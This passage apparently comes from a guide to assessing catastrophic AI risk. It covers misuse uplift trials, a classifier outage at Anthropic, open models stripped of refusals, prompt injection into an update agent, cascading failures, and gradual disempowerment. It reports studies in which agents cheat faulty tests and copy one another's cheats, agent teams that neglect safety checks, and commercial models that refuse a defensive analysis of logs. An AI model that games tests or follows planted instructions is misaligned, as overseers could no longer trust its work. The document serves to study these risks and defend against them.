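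Anthropic's August report applied a similar analysis to new kinds of weapons. By Mowshowitz's account, it estimated a 1–10% chance that each capable actor makes an attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that a success leads to use. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. For ten actors, the range would be roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the overall figures Mowshowitz reports. He doubts that the first two stages are independent, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to achieve. If he is right, a system that improves the odds of success also increases the number of attempts, and an assessor who adjusts only one of these two probabilities will underestimate the system's effect.

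### Measuring uplift

To measure uplift, researchers recruit people who resemble the actor and assign them at random to two groups. Both groups attempt the same task with the usual resources, such as the internet and textbooks, but only one can use the AI system. Graders then score the results without knowing which group each person was in. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the task has to be a harmless substitute that needs similar skills.

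Anthropic's August report cites a study of 2025 models that found a 1.42-fold uplift, according to Mowshowitz. A small trial could produce a ratio like that even if the system made no difference. Suppose 12 of 50 people succeed without the system (24%) and 17 of 50 succeed with it (34%), a ratio of about 1.42. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points worse with the system to 28 points better. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

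Mowshowitz is not very worried by an uplift of 1.42, but does worry about a tenfold acceleration or about people becoming able to do things they previously could not. The stage table supports this view if the uplift affects only one stage. If the same system multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of five stages, however, the whole attempt would become nearly six times as likely to succeed. The ratio is also undefined if nobody succeeds without the system, which is the case that worries Mowshowitz most, because the baseline success rate is then zero. The researchers should therefore report both success rates as well as the ratio.

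The result also depends on which tools the comparison group can use. The trial measures what the new system adds to the existing danger if the group can use a freely downloadable model, and what AI as a whole adds if the group can use only the internet. Anthropic makes a related distinction between the "marginal" risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and the "absolute" risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

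Assessors also need to decide beforehand what result would be too high. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of weapons from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, the company accepts that its models may provide significant uplift but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, since replacing an expert could remove an obstacle that assistance would leave in place. But when a developer rewrites its threshold as its models approach the old one, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the risk is still acceptable.

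### From written answers to real attacks

Many published tests cover only the planning stage. On 18 November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). This is strong evidence that safeguards on answers can fail, but it doesn't show how many people could carry out the plans or how much better the plans were than what the investigators could have written unaided.

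CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five failed its safety test. The test measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists or extremists were using the models. Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* also distinguishes whether a model has dangerous knowledge from whether it will give that knowledge to someone with terrorist intent. An attacker may gain little from either a weak model that answers everything or a strong model that refuses everything.

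A Homeland Security News Wire article reports interviews with 27 former members of the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria, who described using leading AI systems since 2023 to plan operations, study failed attacks and handle weapons more effectively. "Trial and error can kill you," one former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy." If that is accurate, AI had begun to reduce a practical obstacle to attacks as well as help with planning. But the interviews had no comparison group, and according to the article, these cases have not reached the level of mass-casualty attacks.

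Evidence about chemical and biological attempts is thinner. Casper, who co-wrote the Belfer Center's pre-mortem, told the Harvard Gazette that attackers in India had consulted models about making toxic substances such as ricin. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) examines an alleged ricin plot in India, which may be the same case. It reports that AI involvement is unconfirmed and that the accused already knew some toxicology. An assessor could cite the plot as evidence that people make such attempts, but not as evidence of uplift. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* forecasts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Boko Haram interviews fit that forecast so far, although many small gains could together remove an obstacle.

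The gap between writing a plan and carrying it out is much narrower in cyberattacks, because a model that can run commands can do both. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

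This was a test of the models alone, not a comparison of people with and without them. Still, if a model needs no human help, the skill of the person who starts it is no longer an obstacle at that stage. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a real attacker would first have to get around them. An NCSC official also warned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

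### What attackers do with AI now

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers running software that professionals built to test their clients' defences, using cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. The agency said that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that the tools did not give a typical attacker new capabilities. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the attacks mostly go after easy targets, such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems.

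The number of attempts an attacker can make can matter as much as their skill. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into any one hospital. A single attempt will probably fail, but trying 400 hospitals gives a 98% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. A person might give up after a dozen, while an automated system can try them all. An uplift trial that gave each volunteer one target would miss this effect.

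Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) judges uplift in real cases by speed, scale and depth. It describes misuse of the company's models between December 2025 and August 2026, and argues that AI helps attackers throughout an operation, not only in finding software flaws. Using real cases avoids the problem of artificial tasks, but nobody can observe what the same criminals would have done without AI. Anthropic also has difficulty identifying the most dangerous criminals. In another study, it fitted all 13,873 observations of malicious activity into a standard framework of attack techniques, but it says the framework has no categories for the behaviours that distinguish the highest-risk actors.

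The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, supports the view that most attackers still use familiar methods. The agency received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August, 80 of them nationally significant, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Attackers exploited public-facing applications, deceived staff with fake messages, exploited remote services, or misused valid accounts, which is how the stolen login scenario starts.

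None of these figures shows that AI has yet helped cause a catastrophe. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the carmaker more than $260 million in direct losses. That is about a quarter of the $1 billion threshold in the update agent's scope statement. The article also describes a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people in winter. Britain and EU countries attributed that attack to Russia's security service. The article does not attribute either attack to AI, but both are useful to assessors, mainly because they show that some actors already have the motive. The NCSC expects criminals or states to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

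### A barrier that nobody knew was off

Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller systems that check conversations and block those that might help someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that these classifiers had not worked on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, the gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable actors whom the classifiers were meant to stop.

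A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have shown the blocking was off. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards. Tests of the classifiers could not have found the problem, because they only measure how well a classifier works on conversations that reach it. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests that reach it, but 5% of traffic bypasses it. Nearly 6% of dangerous requests would get through. Improving the filter to 99.9% would reduce that only to about 5.1%.

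Even 6% would be too optimistic if attackers could choose their route. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a hostile person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and the filter would not have stopped anything that person did.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period to find out whether anyone had used the gap. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

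The search covered everyone, so it is much stronger evidence than a sample. However, a model had to recognise the dangerous conversations before staff could read them, which is difficult for the same reason that blocking them is. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. People with harmful aims can make dangerous tasks look like this sort of research, and a disguise that gets past a classifier may also get past a later search. A short conversation may still be dangerous if the person needs only one answer.

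Anthropic also retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", because that month's report had not considered the feedback platforms. The revision reflected new knowledge of a barrier, not a change in the models. Anthropic said the discovery increased the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". In another failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which ran without blocking biological classifiers for about two weeks of this unauthorized use. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

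The ability to respond quickly is of little use until someone notices a failure. Companies can check for silent failures by regularly sending a harmless test request, which the filter should block, through every route into the model, including those for staff and contractors. They should then confirm that the filter blocked the request and use a separate system to confirm that the log recorded it.

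### Which models are the likeliest source

The Belfer pre-mortem predicts that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack will probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a closed model with poor safeguards. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the developer of a closed model controls every point of access and can limit what the model learns, train it to refuse, monitor conversations and restrict suspicious users. Combined well, these measures make consistent misuse very difficult. Developers of open-weight models have far fewer reliable options, and users can remove safety training for a few thousand dollars at most. Casper says a search of Hugging Face finds 15,000 models with their refusals removed.

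Tech Against Terrorism's results suggest that the danger comes mainly from modified models. CBS News reports that open and closed models scored similarly in their original form, but every model stripped of its safeguards failed. The score of one of Meta's open models fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3. It was a small model from 2024, so the result shows how completely safeguards can be removed, but not how much help the most capable open models would give.

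Open release also changes the stage analysis. A company with a closed model can try to exclude the most dangerous users, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that releasing the weights exposes a model to actors at every level at once. It suggests that developers may need to set lower capability thresholds for open models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that nobody can recall the weights. If assessors discover after the release that they missed a pathway, they cannot close it by withdrawing the model.

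Most documented criminal activity has so far used closed models, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). But the documented cases probably understate the use of open models, because developers can detect and report misuse of the models they host but can't monitor a model on a criminal's own computer. The NCSC's finding that attackers combine their tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access fits the pre-mortem better than those cases do, at least for cyberattacks. Because access can be resold, a closed model's safeguards must also cover who is really using an account.

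The main reply is that defenders need capable models too. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that they first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work by running an open model, GLM 5.2, on their own computers, which also kept sensitive records inside the company. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a tested open model as a fallback.

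This is a real but limited drawback of strict safeguards. Open weights did not prevent the break-in, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* warns against inferring that a public release would have done so. Developers could give verified security teams access to hosted models with fewer restrictions, though using one here would have meant sending the records outside Hugging Face. Defenders also benefit only if they can act on what they learn. An NCSC pilot used advanced AI to find hundreds of possible flaws in government code, but each real flaw remains open until someone repairs it. A hospital that takes months to install a repair gains less from an open model than a criminal who can exploit the flaw the same evening. The delay is worse for biological weapons, because vaccines and hospital beds take longer to provide than software repairs.

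### The update agent's facilitated scenarios

The assessors can now apply the stage analysis to the update agent. The table includes the stolen login and four further scenarios.

| Scenario | What limits the actor now | What the system removes | Most useful barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal an administrator's login | They must break into each customer and understand its equipment | Both limits, at up to 460 organisations | Approval by the customer through a separate account |
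| An outsider plants instructions in a document the agent reads | No direct way to command hospital computers | The need for a login | Right to install only manufacturers' updates |
| Attackers corrupt an update at the manufacturer | Hospitals install updates at different times | The delay between hospitals | Staged rollout |
| A hospital technician asks the agent to attack a power company | No skill and no access | Both limits, if customers' accounts are not separate | Confining each customer's commands to its own equipment |
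| Thieves copy the model's weights | They lack a skilled attacker | The need for skill, but not for access to customers | The model developer's security |

The stolen login should come first on the list because it gives the criminals both access and skill, while the stolen weights give them only skill. To find out how much of the danger comes from AI, the assessors can imagine that the criminals steal the same login from a company whose update software contains no AI. They would still reach every customer, but they would have to know for themselves how grid equipment works, whereas the agent can work that out for them. Better refusal training would reduce the agent's help, but the criminals could still use the login to reach every customer.

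A barrier that works against the agent's own mistakes may fail against an intruder who can change it. For example, a limit of a few hospitals a night offers no protection if an intruder can raise it from the administrator's account. Criminals can also invent an emergency to use the faster route for urgent repairs. The company should therefore confirm the hospital's approval through contact details already on file, not those in the request.

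Allowing the agent to install only manufacturers' updates stops planted instructions from introducing a new file, but an attacker could still tell the agent to skip a trial or restart a machine. The hospitals' own computers should enforce the rules on trials and restarts too. The limit on installation doesn't protect against a corrupted update from the manufacturer, since the file would arrive with a valid signature. A staged rollout can keep the loss from such an update below the threshold, unless the attackers set the damage to begin at every hospital on the same later date. The assessors would need to record this delayed attack as a separate scenario, with spare equipment and the ability to restore old software as its main barriers.

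Withdrawing the agent would not remove the risk from hostile people. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. The comparison with updating by hand that the scope statement requires is therefore especially important for the stolen login.

The NCSC recommends placing tripwires where no legitimate user would go. The company could add a fictitious hospital with no scheduled work to the agent's customer list. Any command to it would suggest that an intruder is exploring the system or that the agent has strayed from its task. The alarm must go to people outside the administrator's control, and an engineer should check whether the stolen account could switch it off.

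## Systemic pathways: harm that arises through connected systems

The blackout on the cold evening came from the way several vendors' restarts combined, and no single agent was at fault. To find scenarios like this, assessors have to examine the connections between systems. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that many actors share responsibility for such harms, so it is often unclear who should act.

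### Four ways that connections cause harm

A failure in one system can spread to others that depend on it. If a power company loses a substation, for example, a water company's pumps could stop, and a hospital left without mains water could have to close its dialysis unit. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes similar cascades in AI, in which a bug in one model disables systems that rely on it, or an error grows as other systems build on the faulty output. To look for cascades, assessors can imagine that one component has failed and list what else would stop working within an hour, a day and a week.

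Assessors can also estimate r, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If r stays constant and below 1, one initial failure leads to about 1/(1 − r) failures in total, which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the cascade may continue until no connected systems are left to fail. A few extra connections therefore add many more failures in a network that is already tightly connected.

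In a common-cause failure, many sites fail at once because they share a component, even if nothing passes between them. If the model behind the update agent misreads a new kind of device label, it may do so at every hospital on the same morning. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. Disconnecting the hospitals would stop a cascade but not a common-cause failure. Assessors should count how many sites and how many barriers use each component.

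Agents that are each acceptable alone can also cause harm by interacting, as they did on the cold evening. To identify this risk, assessors can look for a resource that several agents use but none manages, such as the grid's spare capacity. They can then ask what would happen if every agent used it in the same way at the same time.

Similar agents may well make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents shared limited capacity. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 out of eight jobs. The average fell to 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and rose to 7.25 when each saw a different number, which gave them a way to choose differently. Different numbers did not help a model called Haiku, whose agents made the same choice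 regardless. The vendors could try something similar by giving each agent a different hour for its restarts.

Finally, dependence or power can accumulate so slowly that no single event stands out. Once hospitals have lost the technicians who could install updates by hand, the agent's seller can raise prices or refuse a safety condition, and a regulator cannot shut the agent down without leaving known flaws unpatched at 400 hospitals. Assessors can detect this gradual change only by repeating measurements, such as how long a hospital would need to change supplier, over several years.

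### The CrowdStrike outage

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 involved no AI, but it shows how several of these mechanisms can combine. The company released the update at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. That was long enough to crash 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows devices according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The outage still caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines, because large organisations that provide essential services are typical customers for this kind of security software.

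The update was a common cause of failure at thousands of organisations. The failures then spread to other people, including airline passengers who had never heard of CrowdStrike. An important barrier had also failed, because a flaw in the program the company used to check such files before release let the faulty file through, according to TechTarget.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already received it. Many kept crashing and restarting, so they could not simply download a correction. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of its Windows sensors (the programs that run on customers' computers) online was over 97% of the pre-update level on 24 July. By 29 July it was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the affected ones probably recovered more slowly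 than the figures suggest.

A similar accident with the update agent would begin as a direct pathway, because one mistaken rollout would be enough to stop the pumps. It would become systemic once the failures worsened one another. A hospital whose pumps stopped would normally borrow pumps from neighbouring hospitals or send patients there, but neither option would work if their pumps had stopped too.

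### Mapping what the update agent depends on

Assessors can find many of these connections by drawing a dependency map. They write the agent's name in the middle of a page, with everything it needs on one side and everything that needs it on the other. Then they do the same for each item, because the important connections are often two or three steps away. For example, the company knows that it supplies a power company, but may not know that the power company supplies the data centre where the agent runs.

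Next, they mark every component that appears more than once or that other vendors also use. For each link, they ask what passes along it and how fast. The table shows part of the result.

| Link | What passes along it | How fast | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer to agent and checker | Changes in the model's behaviour | Hours | Other vendors that use the model |
| Pump manufacturer to agent | Updates, including faulty ones | One night | Most of the 400 hospitals |
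| Agent to power companies | Restarts of equipment | Minutes | Other vendors' agents, which use the same spare capacity |
| Power companies to hospitals and the agent's data centre | Electricity | Immediately | Everyone in the region |
| Login service to the company's engineers | Permission to pause a rollout | Seconds | Hospital staff who use the same service |
| Agent to hospital staff | The habit of leaving updates to the agent | Years | All customers |

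A link is most dangerous when harm can spread through it faster than people can notice and respond. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in just over an hour, which was still too late. The pump fault would leave even less time, because it would reach every hospital before the first pump stopped.

The last step is to find where recovery relies on the thing that failed. The company plans to send repairs through the agent, but the agent cannot reach the hospitals' computers if a bad update has disconnected them from the network. If a failed restart cuts off power to the agent's data centre, the agent cannot reverse the restart. The instructions for installing software by hand may be stored on the computers that no longer start. An engineer may be unable to pause a rollout because the same outage has disabled the login service.

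These problems are fairly cheap to fix. Each device can keep its previous software and a switch that restores it without a network connection. Hospitals can print the instructions, and engineers can have a second way to log in that does not use the shared service.

The map will never be complete, since every supplier has suppliers of its own. Assessors can stop following a branch when its failure would add little to any loss above the threshold, or when people would have plenty of time to replace what it provides. They should update the map whenever the company changes its model or gains an important customer. They will also need outside help, because only the grid operator is likely to know how many vendors plan to restart equipment on the same evening.

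### How AI agents affect one another

Dependency maps usually show electricity, data and commands, but AI agents can also pick up behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with designs fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were told not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code that passed the test anyway.

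When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which labelled a teammate's code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

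Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too, since a rejected cheat still contains a method that passes the test. Warnings from honest agents worked well only if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

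Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, while 64 others always submitted honest work. After three further rounds, the share of agents cheating reached 30% when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

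The evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. In the large networks, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting.

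The update agent could have this problem if its copies at different hospitals share a log of approved jobs. If one copy skips a slow trial and the checker still approves the job, the other copies would see in the log a shortcut that appears to be allowed. To test for this, assessors could plant such an entry in a practice log and count how many copies also skip the trial.

Teams of AI agents can also take less care than a single agent, even without a bad example to follow. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with the data provided, so the result showed how the agents had weighed safety against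 cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 but about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An assessor therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on a different task.

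Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to repair harm they noticed outside their own part of the work. Controlling for these differences reduced the average gap on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap on the news task less well. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and give one agent the authority to repair any part of the program. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, which casts doubt on the update agent's main safeguard, a review by a second copy of its model.

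Agents that work for different people also face the problem that their users want different things. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) created 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for approved code, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups sharing an order or booking. They compared teams of agents, one for each user, against a single coordinator that served everyone.

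The coordinator generally did better. With Claude Opus 5, teams sharing the computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. At the clinic, when information about each patient arrived over several calls, teams using GPT-5.6-sol handled 57% of urgent cases successfully, compared with 93% for the coordinator. Success meant seeing the urgent patient in time and rebooking the patient who lost a slot.

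The reasons varied. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that did anything about the computing budget fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, agents nearly always sent the important request to the agent that made the booking, but that agent often committed before receiving it. Some problems had simple solutions. Clearer instructions raised the success rate of the Opus 5 clinic teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Separate agents therefore do not necessarily do worse, although each setting needed its own remedy.

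The cold evening example has the same structure as the shared budget example, since each vendor's agent serves its own customers and all of them use the grid's spare capacity. The grid operator could coordinate restarts by assigning times. Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be nobody to act as coordinator when a shared system arises without a plan. A coordinator is also a new shared component, so a failure in its scheduling system could send every vendor the same wrong time.

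None of these experiments came close to a catastrophe. The agents wrote small programs and booked imaginary appointments, and the researchers planted many of the cheats and built the conflicts into the tasks. The results are good evidence that individual steps in a systemic scenario can occur, such as a bad practice spreading or every agent leaving a problem to the others. They do not measure how often this happens in real deployments, or how likely people are to step in before losses become large.

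### When separate risks can be added

Assessors with a list of scenarios may want a total. They can add expected losses, meaning each loss multiplied by its probability, even if the scenarios are connected. For any two losses X and Y,

E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y]

Suppose each of the 400 hospitals has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a failure that kills one patient. The expected total is four deaths a year, whether the failures are independent or share a single cause.

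However, the chance of a catastrophe depends heavily on whether the failures are connected. If they are independent, more than 50 deaths in a year is practically impossible, but if one shared fault causes them all, there is a 1 in 100 chance of 400 deaths. This difference is visible in the risk curve but not in the average.

The rule also requires X and Y to be the losses that would occur given everything else that happens. Assessors usually estimate the losses from each scenario as if everything else were working normally, so adding these estimates can give the wrong total. Suppose that taking hospital generators out of service for an hour harms nobody while the mains power is on, and that a power cut kills two patients while the generators are working. If both happen together, 80 patients die, but adding the separate losses gives only two deaths.

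For two events A and B, the full formula is

expected loss = p(A) × L(A) + p(B) × L(B) + p(A and B) × [L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B)]

where p is a probability and L is a loss. The separate figures for A and B give the right total only if the last term is zero. If the power cut has a yearly chance of 1 in 20, and the two events coincide with a chance of 1 in 2,000, the interaction raises expected deaths from 0.10 to about 0.14 a year. That looks like a small correction, but only the combination exceeds the loss threshold of 50. The term in square brackets can also be negative. A blackout and a pump fault may threaten the same patients, and adding the two death tolls would count those patients twice.

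### Catastrophe by accumulation

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI may cause many separate harms across society, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lower wages, and that these may interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The combined damage could be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bales assumes that power remains divided among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system pursues a goal without limit, so the danger does not depend on a single system taking over.

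Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on harms. That focus is reasonable for generating scenarios, but it provides no basis for a probability because it leaves out benefits that could offset the harms. For instance, if AI improves defences against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers, one of the harms may shrink instead of adding to the others.

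Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which fake content has ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

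The example only weakly supports the hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a modest shock should be enough once society has become fragile, but blackouts on three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. A more convincing scenario would use a shock that today's institutions could handle and explain why those of 2040 could not. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived earlier collapses, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. But the pandemic also supports the objection, because the world economy recovered from it.

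*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that needs no sudden collapse. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and governments rely on taxpayers for money and on officials and soldiers to carry out orders, which they could refuse to do. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to look after them. Competition makes this hard to stop, since a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not. People might stay prosperous but lose influence or, in the severe version, become unable to afford land, energy or food.

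*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests how the process might begin in ordinary work. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone while producing work that reflects human values less well.

Chin's sketch of gradual loss of control left open why governments would not tax the machines and support everyone. Kulveit and colleagues answer that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare this with countries that rely on income such as oil revenue, whose governments tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison gives the argument some support. Norway is a counterexample, since it has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs Norwegians to run its government and serve in its army.

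### Would societies adapt?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat people as onlookers. According to Jedlička, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes the harm worse but none that slows it. People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, demanding rules on the use of AI among other things. The EU, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

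The objection is a good reason to include resistance in these scenarios, but Jedlička overstates how little the two papers cover it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and stop it. They answer that the institutions people would use to resist are under the same pressures, and that AI could help governments prevent protests. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance could also cause harm, as Jedlička expects that AI may provoke major social conflict, possibly before the technology has its full effect.

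Gradual scenarios are also hard to refute, because almost any event can seem to fit them. Growing wealth may hide a loss of influence, a successful strike may be only a temporary recovery of it, and a calm decade may mean only that the trigger has not yet occurred. Assessors can guard against this by writing down in advance what they expect to see if the scenario is wrong, and when they will check.

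To measure gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's and AI's shares of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A fall in labour's share would not be enough to show disempowerment, because the disputed claim is that people lose influence when institutions stop needing their work. If labour's share halved over ten years but voters still removed unpopular governments and regulators still withdrew AI systems that the public rejected, that would count against the claim. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegating work to AI is not enough for permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the power to decide, to replace the system and to revise the arrangement.

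The most informative test of the accumulative hypothesis is how long societies take to recover from shocks of similar size. If recovery from power cuts, cyberattacks and market crashes does not slow as AI spreads, resilience is probably not declining in the way Kasirzadeh describes. For a polycrisis, researchers could check whether disruptions do more damage when they coincide than when they happen at different times. No single result would refute any of these scenarios, but each should change how likely an assessor considers them.

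The update agent's company can run a much cheaper test for the slow scenario, in which hospitals lose the ability to install updates by hand. Twice a year, the company could ask 20 randomly chosen hospitals to disconnect the agent for a weekend and install one urgent update by hand on spare equipment. Before the first drill, the assessors would record that they will lower the scenario's probability if the typical installation time stays under 24 hours for two years, and raise it if the time doubles. A hospital that declines because nobody on its staff can do the work would count as a failure.

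## Estimating likelihood and severity

A list of scenarios doesn't show which ones a company should address first. Jackson and colleagues observe that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still descriptive, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or comparing their importance. To go further, assessors have to estimate how often each scenario begins, how likely each barrier is to fail, and how large the loss would be.

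### One pathway, stage by stage

An estimate is easier to check if each stage of the scenario has its own figure. All the figures below for the update agent are invented.

Take the pathway in which the agent spreads a hidden fault to many hospitals. The assessors make four estimates:

- The agent submits a dangerously faulty update for installation at every hospital 0.2 times a year, or once in five years.
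- The checker approves one in ten of these updates (0.1).
- A rollback monitor, which tracks updated devices and restores their old software if they malfunction, fails to act in time in one case in ten (0.1).
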